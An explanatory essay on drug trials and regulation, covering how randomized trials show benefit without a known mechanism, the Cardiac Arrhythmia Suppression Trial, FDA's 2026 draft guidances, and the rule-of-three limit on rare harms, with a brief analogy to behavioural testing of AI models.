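# Randomized trials as assurance without mechanism, and their limits for rare harms

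## How new drugs are tested and approved

Before a company can sell a new drug, it must convince a regulator that the drug works and that its benefits outweigh its harms. In the United States the regulator is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and most of the evidence comes from clinical trials, experiments in which investigators give the drug to people and record what happens. In a randomized trial, chance decides who gets the drug and who gets the comparison, often a placebo (a dummy treatment with no active ingredient), so a clear difference between the groups is hard to attribute to anything but the drug. People can run such a trial and trust its result without knowing the drug's mechanism, the chain of causes in the body that produces its effect. But trials can easily miss rare harms. If a drug kills one patient in 20,000, a trial that gives it to 2,000 people will most likely end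 without any deaths from it.

### From tens of people to thousands

Researchers first give the compound to animals to find a suitable dose for humans and to learn whether it damages any major organ (Aronson, La Caze and colleagues, 2018, *The use of mechanistic evidence in drug approval*). Human trials follow in phases. US federal regulations list three before approval, which usually run in order but can overlap (eCFR, *Phases of an investigation*).

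Phase 1 is the drug's first use in humans. It generally involves 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers, although drugs with harsh effects, such as many cancer treatments, are tested in patients instead. Investigators raise the dose in steps, watch for side effects, and measure how the body absorbs and eliminates the drug. Some phase 1 studies also examine the drug's mechanism, but before phase 2, investigators mainly need to know enough about the drug's concentrations and effects in the body to design a sound trial.

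In phase 2, researchers give the drug to people who have the disease, usually no more than several hundred, and compare them with a control group. They want to know whether the drug seems to work, at what dose, and which common side effects appear in the short term. Early in this phase they often settle for a biomarker, a measurement that tends to move with the patient's health, such as blood pressure for a drug meant to prevent strokes.

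Phase 3 trials are large comparative trials that test whether a drug helps patients on an outcome that matters and collect enough safety data to weigh that benefit against the harms. According to the FDA's public guide to the phases, they usually enroll 300 to 3,000 people and last one to four years. By the guide's figures, about a third of drugs move from phase 2 to phase 3, and 25 to 30% of those move beyond phase 3, so 8 to 10 of every 100 drugs that enter phase 2 get that far.

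Most of the evidence on a drug's safety at approval comes from phase 3. According to the same guide, less common side effects may go undetected in the earlier phases, and phase 3 is more likely to reveal rare ones. That is true compared with phase 2, but phase 3 gives little assurance about a harm that affects one person in 20,000, and millions of people may take a popular drug.

Phase 4 trials take place after approval and typically enrol several thousand volunteers. Regulators sometimes approve a drug on condition that the company runs further studies, usually to watch for unexpected adverse effects.

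### Substantial evidence

According to the Congressional Research Service's *How FDA Approves Drugs and Regulates Their Safety and Effectiveness*, FDA's reviewers have three main concerns when a company applies for approval: whether the drug is safe and effective in its proposed use, whether the label is appropriate, and whether the manufacturing is sound. The Act of 1938 let FDA keep a drug off the market, or take it off, for being unsafe. The effectiveness requirement came in 1962, when Congress directed FDA to refuse any new drug that lacks "substantial evidence" of effectiveness, according to a US Supreme Court opinion on FindLaw.

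FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft guidance for companies, reprints the statutory definition of substantial evidence. The definition requires "adequate and well-controlled investigations", including clinical ones, by qualified experts. Such experts must be able to conclude from these investigations, "fairly and responsibly", that the drug will have the effect its label claims when used as the label directs.

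The Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies* sets out what makes an investigation adequate and well-controlled. Its stated purpose is to separate the drug's effect from spontaneous change in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Each design requirement addresses one or more of these influences. A control group shows how patients fare without the drug. Random assignment keeps investigators from steering the healthier patients into one group. Blinding keeps participants and investigators from knowing who got which treatment, so that their hopes do not bias the results. Poor execution can still undermine a well-designed trial. FDA gives the example of a randomized, blinded trial from which so many participants drop out that the missing data could have produced the result.

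For decades FDA normally expected two such trials, partly to reduce the risk of approving a useless drug. By convention, a trial's designers accept a 1 in 40 chance that a useless drug will pass by luck (a one-sided significance level of 0.025). Requiring two independent trials cuts that chance to 1 in 1,600. The statute also lets FDA accept one trial together with "confirmatory evidence", and in February 2026 the agency made that the standard route (Eyes On Eyecare, *New FDA policy shifts to single pivotal trial standard for NDAs*, 2026). Under the June draft, a company with a single trial generally needs either strong confirmatory evidence, normally from other well-controlled trials of the same drug or related ones, or a trial that is highly persuasive by itself.

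To approve a drug, the FDA must find it safe as well as effective. Because every drug has adverse effects, "safe" in practice means that the benefits outweigh the risks when the drug is used as labeled. A drug with greater risks may need a larger and more certain benefit. Approval therefore does not mean that a drug is free of harms, even those that the trials were large enough to measure.

### Approval without a mechanism

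The statutory definition does not require an explanation of how the drug works, and the labelling rules confirm that this is deliberate. Every modern prescription label has a subsection, 12.1, on mechanism of action. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), this subsection "must contain a statement about the lack of information" if the mechanism is not known. FDA's *Clinical Pharmacology Section of Labeling for Human Prescription Drug and Biological Products* (2016) adds that companies must avoid speculative claims about mechanisms they have not tested.

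Many approved drugs have no established mechanism of action. Araujo, Kwon and Seoane-Vazquez (2013), in *What do we know about the mechanism of action of drugs*, read the labels of all 902 new drugs and biologics (medicines from living sources, such as antibodies) that the FDA approved between 1980 and 2012, and classified each mechanism as known, unknown or hypothesized. The mechanism was known for 67.6% of the drugs and 85.2% of the biologics, which leaves roughly 275 products, or three in ten, without an established mechanism. The known share was 92.9% for drugs that act on infections, but only 19.8% for nervous-system drugs and 6.3% for antiepileptics.

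These figures come from a conference abstract. They also depend on how companies word their labels, so a "hypothesized" mechanism may be nearly certain in one case and a guess in another. Araujo and colleagues also found no significant difference in known mechanisms for products withdrawn for safety reasons. That is weak evidence, because such withdrawals are few and the comparison could easily have missed a real difference.

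The review *Computational analyses of mechanism of action (MoA)* gives the example of metformin, a standard treatment for type 2 diabetes. Doctors have prescribed it for decades, but scientists still do not fully understand how it works.

Aronson and colleagues argue that evidence about mechanisms informs nearly every step of approval. They follow the pharmacologist Lewis Sheiner in describing drug development as alternating cycles of learning and confirming. Researchers learn how the drug enters the body, what it acts on and how it leaves, and they use this to choose doses and participants for the trials that confirm the benefit. For example, when doctors treat deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in a deep vein, usually in the leg) with enoxaparin, they usually set the dose by body weight, because the processes that clear the drug from the body tend to vary with weight. Aronson and colleagues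 also want approval committees to review mechanistic evidence systematically alongside the trials, partly because trials are often too small to measure harms. Their proposal concerns how regulators should use such evidence when they have it, and regulators still approve drugs without it.

The 2026 draft gives mechanism a more technical role, in estimating the odds that a drug works before its decisive trial. Suppose 1,000 candidate drugs each get one trial, and a useless drug has the usual 1 in 40 chance of passing by luck. Each trial has 90% power, meaning a 90% chance of detecting an effect of a given size if the effect is real. If half of the drugs work, about 450 of them pass, along with 12 or 13 useless ones, so fewer than 3% of the passes are false. If only one drug in ten works, 90 good drugs pass along with 22 or 23 useless ones, so one pass in five is false, though the trials are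 just as rigorous. FDA names a poorly understood disease and mechanism as a reason to set the starting odds low, and in such cases it may expect a stricter significance level, which makes approval harder but does not rule it out.

Knowledge of a drug's mechanism also counts for less than it might have. In its 2026 revision of the draft, FDA removed the 2019 version's heading for a single trial with "strong mechanistic support". Early-phase findings, including those about mechanism, can still support a highly persuasive trial.

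### Measuring harm

An invented example can introduce the few terms needed to judge a drug's risks. A company gives a migraine drug to 50 people in phase 1 and 250 in phase 2. In phase 3, 1,000 patients take the drug and 1,000 take a placebo. Over three months, 20 people in the drug group and 5 in the placebo group develop a rash.

| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Adverse event | Any harmful occurrence after a treatment, whether or not the treatment caused it | Each of the 25 rashes |
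| Harm rate | The share of people exposed in which a given harm occurs | 20 in 1,000, or 2% |
| Background rate | How often the same harm occurs without the treatment | 5 in 1,000, or 0.5% |
| Excess risk | The harm rate with the treatment minus the background rate | 1.5 percentage points, or 15 extra rashes per 1,000 people |
| Relative risk | The harm rate with the treatment divided by the rate without it | 4 |
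| Safety database | Everyone who received the drug in studies before approval | 50 + 250 + 1,000 = 1,300 people |
| Upper limit | The highest harm rate still compatible with the data, here at 95% confidence | About 2.9% |

The comparison supports a claim about the group, but nobody can identify the 15 patients whose rash the drug caused, so any single rash remains an adverse event. Excess risk and relative risk can give very different impressions of the same harm. If a drug raises the rate of an illness from 1 in a million to 10 in a million, the relative risk is 10, which sounds alarming, and the excess risk is 9 cases per million people.

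The 2% is an estimate from one group of 1,000 patients, and another 1,000 might have produced 14 rashes or 27. The upper limit, a kind of confidence limit, is the highest the true rate could be before a count as low as 20 became surprising. If the true rate were 2.9%, a group of this size would have 20 rashes or fewer only about 5% of the time, and at higher rates even less often. Rates above 2.9% are therefore hard to reconcile with the data, at 95% confidence. If nobody in the drug group had developed a rash, the estimate would have been zero, but the upper limit would still have been above zero.

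### The same reasoning for AI models

An AI language model is a program that responds to a prompt, the input from a user or another program, by producing text and, in many products, taking actions such as running code. Developers shape its behaviour by adjusting billions of internal numbers during training rather than writing it line by line, and nobody can yet predict from those numbers everything the model will do. Deployment is the model's release to users, together with the inputs it then receives. Before deployment, developers rely heavily on behavioural tests, in which they run the model on chosen inputs and score its outputs without explaining its internal workings. A model's harm rate is the share of its outputs in which a given harm occurs, and its mechanism is the chain of causes inside the program that leads to an output. Drug companies and AI developers both release products based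 largely on observed results, and those products are then used in far more cases than were tested.

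## Showing that a drug works from outcomes alone

A randomized trial can show that a drug causes a benefit even when nobody knows how it works, because the inference depends only on how investigators form, treat and compare the groups.

### Why random assignment supports a causal claim

Each patient in a trial has two possible outcomes, one with the drug and one without it, and the drug's effect on that patient is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both, so investigators estimate the average effect instead. If chance alone decides who gets the drug, the treated group is a random sample of everyone in the trial, so its average outcome estimates what the average would have been if all of them had taken the drug. The placebo group's average estimates what it would have been if none of them had. The difference between the two averages estimates the drug's average effect, and this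 reasoning doesn't require knowing how the drug acts or what else influences the disease.

Ordinary medical records do not support the same inference, because people who take a drug differ from people who do not, often in ways that nobody has measured. *Influence of Adherence to Treatment and Response of Cholesterol on Mortality* (Coronary Drug Project Research Group, 1980) reports on a trial that gave heart attack survivors either clofibrate, a cholesterol drug, or a placebo. Among the men on clofibrate, 15.0% of those who took at least 80% of their capsules died within five years, against 24.6% of those who took fewer. The placebo group had a similar gap, 15.1% against 28.2%, so men who took their capsules reliably evidently had better prospects for some reason other than the drug. Most of the placebo group's gap remained after the investigators adjusted for 40 characteristics recorded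 at the start. The randomized comparison gave the right answer without anyone identifying that reason. Five-year mortality was 20.0% among all men assigned to clofibrate and 20.9% among all those assigned to placebo, which is no clear difference.

Chance balances the groups only approximately, and the balance improves with size. Suppose one patient in five carries an unknown gene that doubles the risk of death from 10% to 20%. With 50 patients in each group, the shares of carriers could easily differ by 8 percentage points. With 8,600 in each group, a gap of more than 1.2 points would be unusual, and a gap that size would shift the death rate by only about 0.12 points. The confidence interval around a trial's result already allows for such imbalances, including imbalances in causes nobody has thought of.

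Randomization makes the groups alike only at the start. If doctors know who is on the placebo, they may watch those patients more closely or add other treatments, and disappointed patients may drop out. Blinding keeps later care the same in both groups, so the drug remains the only systematic difference between them. Blinding can fail even in a formally double-blind trial. FDA describes a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, where the drug's effects are so noticeable that people can tell who is taking it. Hope and encouragement can make patients walk farther, so the agency may refuse to count such a trial.

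### A worked example

The ISIS-2 Collaborative Group (1988), in *Randomised Trial of Intravenous Streptokinase, Oral Aspirin, Both, or Neither*, enrolled 17,187 people with a suspected heart attack and randomly assigned them to a month of daily aspirin or placebo. A separate random assignment tested streptokinase, which dissolves clots. Within five weeks, 804 of the 8,587 people assigned to aspirin had died of diseases of the heart or blood vessels, compared with 1,016 of the 8,600 assigned to placebo.

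The death rates were 9.4% with aspirin and 11.8% without it, a difference of 2.45 percentage points. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in this difference, is 0.47 points. To calculate it, each group's death rate is multiplied by its survival rate and divided by the number of people in the group, and the standard error is the square root of the sum of the two results. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from 1.5 to 3.4 points, or 15 to 34 deaths prevented per 1,000 patients. If aspirin had no effect, a benefit this large would occur by chance less than once in ten million trials.

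By 1988 researchers knew a good deal about how aspirin stops platelets, the blood cells that start clots, from clumping together, but the calculation would have been the same without that knowledge. The result concerns an average over the people enrolled, and applying it to different patients takes further knowledge, as the philosopher Nancy Cartwright and the economist Angus Deaton have stressed.

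The interval has its stated meaning only if the investigators chose the outcome and the analysis beforehand. If a drug does nothing and its developer tests 20 unrelated outcomes, each with a 1 in 40 chance of a false success, the chance that at least one will look like a success is about 40%. The ISIS-2 investigators illustrated the danger by dividing their patients by astrological sign. Aspirin seemed slightly harmful for patients born under Gemini or Libra but was strongly beneficial for everyone else. Nobody believes star signs alter the effect of aspirin, but a similar split by age or kidney function could easily have entered treatment guidelines. The FDA therefore expects investigators to specify a single primary analysis in advance, in enough detail for others to reproduce it, and to adjust for multiple testing when a trial tests several doses or outcomes.

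### The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial

In the 1980s, doctors were prescribing encainide and flecainide, two drugs already on the US market, to heart attack survivors whose ventricles, the heart's main pumping chambers, produced frequent premature beats. No one had shown that these patients lived longer on the drugs, but doctors had good reasons to think they would. Survivors with frequent premature beats were more likely to die suddenly than other survivors. Many sudden deaths begin with a lethal arrhythmia, or irregular heartbeat, which a premature beat can set off. Both drugs slow the electrical signal through the heart muscle and suppress premature beats very effectively.

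The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute began a trial in 1987 to find out. Its patients had survived a heart attack, had weakened hearts, and had at least six premature beats an hour, with few or no symptoms from them. Before randomization, each patient tried one or more of three drugs (encainide, flecainide and moricizine) until one of them cut the premature beats by at least 80%. Only patients who responded were then randomly assigned, either to the drug that had worked for them or to a matching placebo. This design favored the drugs, because anyone who reacted badly in the tryout had already left, and everyone who remained had a drug that suppressed their premature beats.

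In April 1989 the trial's organizers stopped encainide and flecainide early, because too many of the patients taking them were dying. Echt, Liebson and colleagues (1991), in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo*, reported the final counts after an average of ten months:

| | Encainide or flecainide (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
|---|---|---|
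| Deaths from arrhythmia | 43 | 16 |
| Deaths from other heart causes | 17 | 5 |
| Deaths from other causes | 3 | 5 |
| All deaths | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The excess risk was 4.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval about 2.5 to 7.2), or roughly one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Most of the extra deaths came from arrhythmia, which the drugs were meant to prevent. Echt and colleagues could not explain these deaths. Cardiologists later suspected that, in heart muscle short of blood, a slowed signal can more easily circle back and excite the muscle again, which starts a new arrhythmia. Moricizine did no better in a follow-up trial, where 17 of 665 patients died in their first two weeks on it, against 3 of 660 who were not taking it.

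Without a control group, doctors would probably have kept missing the harm. Heart attack survivors with frequent premature beats often die even without the drug, so a doctor who lost a patient on flecainide had no particular reason to blame it. An earlier pilot study of 502 patients had confirmed that the drugs suppressed premature beats, but with only about 100 patients on each treatment, it was far too small to reveal much about survival. The main trial could detect the harm with about 1,500 patients because the harm was so common.

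### Outcomes that stand in for the one that matters

Premature beats served as a surrogate endpoint, a measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome patients care about because it changes sooner or is easier to record. Patients with more premature beats did die more often, but a drug's effect on the beats also had to predict its effect on survival. This can fail in at least two ways. Premature beats may partly be a sign of a scarred heart, in which case removing them leaves the scar. A drug can also have other effects that do not show up in the surrogate, as encainide and flecainide evidently did.

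This is partly an empirical matter, and other surrogates have a better record. Trials of several kinds of blood pressure drug have measured strokes directly and repeatedly shown that lowering pressure tends to prevent them. FDA asks for this kind of evidence, which connects a drug's effect on the surrogate with its effect on a clinical outcome. A surrogate with such evidence can support ordinary approval. One that is only "reasonably likely" to predict benefit can support accelerated approval, an earlier route for drugs that treat serious conditions, usually with further trials to follow. In the June 2026 draft, FDA prefers a clinical endpoint wherever it is feasible. The law firm Arnold & Porter suggests in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) that this could foreshadow a less favorable attitude to accelerated approval in general.

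### How much should mechanism count?

Evidence-based medicine, a movement that took shape in the early 1990s, generalized from cases like this one. Its founders urged doctors to look for clinical trials and stop treating a physiological rationale as sufficient grounds for a treatment. The 2011 ranking from the Oxford Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine places mechanism-based reasoning last, below uncontrolled series of patients. The best argument for this is that a mechanistic prediction depends on several steps all being right. If there are five independent steps, each 90% likely to hold, all five hold only 59% of the time. Even when they do, the prediction leaves out the drug's other effects. A trial that counts deaths measures the combined result of all the drug's effects on survival, known or unknown.

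In *Interpreting Causality in the Health Sciences* (2007), the philosophers Federica Russo and Jon Williamson hold that establishing a causal claim normally takes evidence that the cause makes a difference to the effect and evidence that a mechanism connects them. The arrhythmia trial is consistent with this view, because Russo and Williamson don't accept mechanism alone either. Their best argument is that trials can mislead too. Leonard Leibovici (2001) took the records of 3,393 patients who had been in hospital with bloodstream infections years before, randomly divided them into two groups, and had someone pray for one group. That group had had shorter fevers and hospital stays, and both differences were statistically significant. Leibovici wanted to see whether doctors would believe a sound design when the result was absurd. Most people would attribute the result to chance, because no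 mechanism could let a prayer in 2000 shorten a fever in the 1990s.

But demanding a mechanism can do harm. In 1847 the Vienna obstetrician Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors wash their hands in chlorinated lime before they examined women in labour. Deaths in the clinic fell from 11.4% of mothers in 1846 to 1.3% in 1848. Many of his colleagues were unpersuaded, partly because he could not explain the effect in terms they accepted, and women elsewhere went on dying of an infection that doctors could have prevented. Defenders of the Russo-Williamson thesis can reply that they ask only for evidence that some mechanism exists, not knowledge of its details. A large, well-run trial is itself strong evidence of a mechanism, since little else could have produced the difference. On that reading, the thesis adds little to what a regulator already requires when trials are large, and matters mainly when they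 are small or conflict with each other.

Jeremy Howick, a philosopher who worked on the Oxford ranking, takes a middle position. In *Exposing the Vanities—and a Qualified Defense—of Mechanistic Reasoning in Health Care Decision Making* (2011), he argues that mechanistic reasoning has a poor record because people usually know only part of the mechanism and forget that the rest of the body responds. He would still count it as evidence if the knowledge of the mechanism has no important gaps and the reasoning explicitly allows for the mechanism being complex and working only some of the time. These conditions are hard to apply, because people can wrongly believe they have met them. In 1987, many cardiologists would probably have said that they understood premature beats well enough.

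FDA's practice comes close to Howick's position. It approves drugs whose mechanism is unknown, but under the June draft it may also accept mechanistic evidence as support for a single trial. For this, the disease must be well understood and the drug must directly target its cause, as when a treatment corrects a single faulty gene or enzyme. Requiring both kinds of evidence in every case would have kept many useful drugs off the market, but ignoring mechanism would discard information that helps in choosing doses, estimating how likely a drug is to work before a trial, and evaluating treatments for diseases too rare to allow a trial.

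### Approval where a randomized trial is impossible

On 23 February 2026, the FDA proposed relying more on mechanism in those rare diseases. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the use of the Plausible Mechanism Framework* (2026), covers treatments designed for a very small number of patients with a known genetic or molecular defect. It focuses on gene editing and on drugs that act on RNA, the molecule that carries a gene's instructions. One precedent is Baby KJ, an infant with a rare condition who received the first personalized therapy made with the gene-editing tool CRISPR. Under the draft, a company would have to identify the abnormality that causes the disease, aim the treatment at it, know how the disease progresses without treatment, confirm that the treatment reached its target, and show that patients improved.

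The framework still requires evidence that patients get better, however plausible the mechanism, but it gives up the randomized control group. Investigators instead compare each patient's course after treatment with the patient's own earlier course and with records of untreated patients. FDA accepts that this works best when the effect is rapid, dramatic and unlikely to have happened spontaneously. If a child with a disease that always progresses begins to recover within weeks of treatment, little else could explain the recovery. For slower diseases the agency expects robust records of untreated patients and a justification for not running a randomized trial. The arrhythmia drugs would have fared badly under these rules even though they hit their target, because the survival of heart attack patients varies too much for a comparison with old records to show whether the drugs worked.

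The largest departure from relying on outcomes concerns patients whose exact mutation no trial has covered. Many gene editors use an interchangeable guide, a short piece of RNA that leads the editor to a particular place in the genome. Once FDA has approved a product for some mutations in a gene, a company could add guides for others based on laboratory evidence that the new guide makes the right edit and a check for edits in the wrong places. For those patients, evidence of mechanism would entirely replace evidence of outcomes, at least at the time of approval.

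Testing a drug in only a few patients weakens the evidence of safety more than the evidence of benefit. Dramatic recoveries in a handful of patients can be convincing, but a harm that affects one patient in ten has about a 35% chance of not appearing in the first ten. FDA acknowledges that safety data will be limited when a company applies for approval, and says that it may require more afterward. Accepting this uncertainty may still be reasonable for a child who would otherwise die, but much less so for someone with a milder disease.

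In mid-June, the framework was still a draft marked "not for implementation" on FDA's page. In October the agency opened a broader Rare Disease Framework Initiative, which is meant to match the evidence it asks for to what small patient populations can provide (FDA announcement, 2026). A public meeting followed on 28 October. Acting Commissioner Kyle Diamantas wrote on 5 November, in FDA's *Delivering Answers and Hope for Rare Disease Families* (2026), that the agency would use the comments to shape the initiative, so its final form is unsettled. Diamantas said the work is urgent because nearly 95% of rare disease patients have no approved treatment.

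### One pivotal trial as the default

The change to a single pivotal trial, the trial on which approval chiefly rests, affects far more drugs, including those for common diseases. Commissioner Marty Makary and Vinay Prasad, who headed FDA's centre for biologics, announced it in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 February. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Advances a “Plausible Mechanism” Framework for Rare Disease Drug Development* (2026), Congress allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence in 1997, as an exception, and FDA used the exception widely for cancer and rare diseases. Roughly half of the drugs it approved in 2025 had one phase 3 study behind them. In practice, the main change is that FDA's reviewers would have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies used to have to justify relying on one.

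Makary and Prasad named some circumstances in which reviewers still should, such as when a drug has a vague or nonspecific mechanism or a trial measures only a surrogate or short-term outcome. Encainide and flecainide would have qualified because they were tested only on premature beats, a surrogate outcome. FDA's June draft adds trials whose participants do not represent the people expected to take the drug, and trials too small or too short to judge safety reliably.

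Relying on one trial instead of two is faster and less expensive, and it spares patients a second round of placebo when the first trial has already shown that a drug saves lives. It also gives less protection against a lucky result, though a stricter test can restore that. A single trial held to a significance level of 1 in 1,600 would pass a useless drug as rarely as two trials at the usual 1 in 40. But no significance level corrects a flaw in the trial itself, such as failed blinding or an unsuitable comparison group. FDA notes that two trials of different designs are less likely to share an unrecognized flaw, and that even an exact repeat may reproduce the original's bias. In some cases the draft accepts a higher risk of a lucky result by allowing a threshold weaker than 1 in 40, for instance when a disease is rare and deadly and has no good treatment.

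This policy is also unfinished. The FDA still listed the guidance as a draft in late August, with comments due by 22 September. Makary and Prasad have both left their posts. A draft does not bind companies or the agency, although the 1997 law already lets reviewers approve drugs based on one trial.

The second trial also provided safety data. If each trial gives the drug to 1,000 people, dropping one trial removes 1,000 people from the safety database. FDA warns that a trial big enough to prove benefit may be too small or too short to show that a drug is safe, and that a company may need a larger or additional trial for that reason alone.

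## Calculating the harm rate that a trial with no cases can exclude

Suppose 1,500 people take a new drug in trials and none of them has a seizure. The drug may never cause seizures, or it may cause them too rarely to show up among 1,500 people. We can't tell which from the trials alone, but we can rule out high rates. A drug that gave one person in 50 a seizure would almost certainly have caused some among 1,500. By the rule of three, if no case occurs among n people, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3/n, which here is 3/1,500, or 1 in 500.

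### Deriving the rule

Call the harm rate p. Each person has a chance of 1 − p of escaping the harm. If one person's outcome has no bearing on another's, the chance that all n people escape is (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as the rate rises. The upper limit is the rate at which it has fallen to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking the nth root of both sides gives the exact formula:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The answer is close to 3/n because taking natural logarithms of the first equation gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so n × p is about 3. Since n × p is also the average number of cases that a trial of this size would produce, a trial with no cases excludes any rate at which investigators should have expected three or more.

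The approximation is always slightly higher than the exact value. With 10 people it gives 30%, while the exact formula gives 26%. With 20 people the figures are 15% and 14%, and with 100 they are 3% and 2.95%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends the rule for groups of more than 30.

Eypasch and colleagues wrote for surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations with no deaths or serious complications. They took published series in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured major blood vessel, and calculated the upper limit of the risk for each. The limits ran from 4 to 120 in 1,000. A small series has a high limit because it includes too few patients to rule out a high risk, not because its surgeons were more dangerous.

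### Higher confidence, and one or two cases

For 99% confidence, 0.01 replaces 0.05 in the calculation. The natural logarithm of 0.01 is −4.605, so the limit becomes about 4.6/n. A trial with the same 1,500 people can then exclude only rates above 1 in 326, because greater confidence from the same data requires a weaker claim.

If one person has a seizure, the upper limit is the rate at which the chance of seeing at most one case is 5%. If m is the expected number of cases, then e^(−m) × (1 + m) = 0.05, and solving this numerically gives m = 4.74. The table extends the calculation to two cases.

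| Cases seen | 95% upper limit | With 1,500 people | 99% upper limit | With 1,500 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 1 in 500 | 4.6/n | 1 in 326 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 1 in 316 | 6.6/n | 1 in 226 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 1 in 238 | 8.4/n | 1 in 178 |

Anyone planning a study should allow for the chance that a case will occur. Excluding a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 takes 3,000 people if none of them has the harm, but about 4,700 if one does. Even if the true rate is only 1 in 10,000, a group of 3,000 has a 26% chance of at least one case, so a study of that size would often fail to exclude 1 in 1,000.

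Statistical software often reports a two-sided 95% interval, which leaves 2.5% at each end. For a trial with no cases among n participants, the upper end of that interval is about 3.7/n, compared with about 3/n for a one-sided 95% limit. Both figures are correct, but people comparing two safety claims need to know which one each claim uses.

### What the 95% means

The 95% describes how reliable the method is over many trials. If the true seizure rate were 1 in 500, about 5% of trials with 1,500 people would end without a seizure. Someone who calculates an upper limit after every trial will therefore get one at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

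The chance that a particular drug with a clean trial has a harm rate below the limit isn't necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how common such harms are among similar drugs. In the same way, the chance that a drug with a successful trial really works depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose that every drug either causes seizures in 1 person in 500 or never causes them. If 2% of drugs are harmful, a drug with a clean trial of 1,500 people has roughly a 1 in 1,000 chance of being one of them. If 90% are harmful, the chance is 31% with the same trial result.

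The upper limit is also a poor guess at the actual rate, which is probably much lower. In *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, Quigley, Revie and Dawson suggest 2/(5n) as a best estimate, which gives 1 in 3,750 for the seizures. The estimate is useful for ranking risks but easy to overinterpret. In one of their examples, 1 in 100 sepsis cases nationally ends in a preventable death, and a hospital that has changed its procedures has had no such deaths among 50 patients. The formula gives 0.8%, which they take as a sign of improvement. But a hospital with no improvement would also have no such deaths among 50 patients about 60% of the time.

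Adding up the limits for separate harms can also overstate the limit for having any of them. If none of the 1,500 people had a seizure, a stroke or liver failure, the upper limit for having any of the three is still 1 in 500, because nobody had any of them. Adding the three separate limits would give 3 in 500.

### Starting from what people already know

A Bayesian analysis gives the probability of each possible harm rate given the data, which is usually what people want to know. But it requires a prior, which specifies how probable each rate was before seeing the data.

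Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, work through an example about contrast agents, substances that make organs easier to see on a scan. An older agent causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients, and a new one has caused none in its first 167. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1.8%, twelve times the older agent's rate. A prior that treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely gives 3/(n + 1), where n is the number of patients, which is also 1.8%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard "neutral" choice, gives about 1.1%. Neither prior is realistic, because both assign a 50% chance, before any data, that the new agent harms more than half of all patients.

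Winkler and colleagues instead assume that the new agent's rate averages 0.15%, like the old one's, with a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. After 167 patients with no cases, the upper limit is 0.11% and the average estimate is 0.022%. When they keep the 0.15% average but vary their confidence in it, the upper limit never exceeds 0.4%.

Still, the shape of the prior has a large effect on the limit. The curve fitted to the two assumptions implies roughly a two in three chance that the new agent harms fewer than one person in a million, which is a bold starting point for a substance whose predecessor harms about one in 670. Another family of priors gives an upper limit of 3/(n + b), so the prior works like b extra patients without a reaction. Matching the older agent's average requires a b of about 666, which gives a limit of 0.36%. The same 167 patients can thus give a limit of 1.8%, 0.36%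 or 0.11%, depending on the starting assumptions.

I doubt a regulator would let a company choose among those, and for an unforeseen harm there is usually no earlier rate to use. The rule of three is the better default for approval decisions. A Bayesian estimate can add to it when there is good evidence on similar drugs and the prior is public.

However, using the upper limit is not always cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for certain genetic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. The rule of three gives an upper limit of 1 in 4,300 for the false-positive rate. At that rate, Casey would have had only about a 2% chance of having the disorder, which affects 1 baby in 250,000. A prior based on expert advice gave an average false-positive rate of 1 in 14,000, which raised the chance to 5%. Because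 using the upper limit made the danger to the baby look smaller, Winkler and colleagues prefer to report the whole range of plausible rates, so that people can use the part relevant to each decision.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that people's outcomes are independent, that the harm rate is constant, and that investigators follow people for long enough and notice every case. Trials often violate at least one of these assumptions, and the true upper limit is then usually higher than 3/n.

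Outcomes are not independent if people share a cause of harm. Suppose the harm comes from an occasional contaminated batch, and the 1,500 people received doses from five batches. If nobody was harmed, the trial provides only five independent observations, all of clean batches, and the upper limit on the share of contaminated batches is 45%.

The calculation doesn't require everyone to have the same risk. If the participants are a random sample of future patients, the limit applies to the average rate among those patients. But a low average can hide a high rate in a small group. If 1% of people carry a gene that makes them vulnerable, a trial of 1,500 will include about 15 carriers, and finding no cases excludes only rates above 18% among them. Participants are also rarely a random sample, and trials often exclude the frailest patients.

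The upper limit is inversely proportional to the share of cases that investigators record, so if they record only half, it doubles to 6/n. Doctors can miss a case by blaming it on the patient's illness, as they could easily have done with deaths on encainide and flecainide. Investigators can also lose touch with people who left the trial because they felt unwell, and these may be the people the drug was harming.

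### How many people take a drug before approval

The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators agree on common standards, has a guideline called E1 on how many people should take a drug before approval if it is meant for long-term use against diseases that are not life-threatening. In the US edition, FDA's *The Extent of Population Exposure to Assess Clinical Safety* (1995), regulators anticipate a total of about 1,500 people, including those who take the drug only briefly. They do not expect this number to be enough to characterize harms that affect fewer than 1 patient in 1,000. By the rule of three, even if none of the 1,500 people has a particular harm, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 500, which is twice that threshold.

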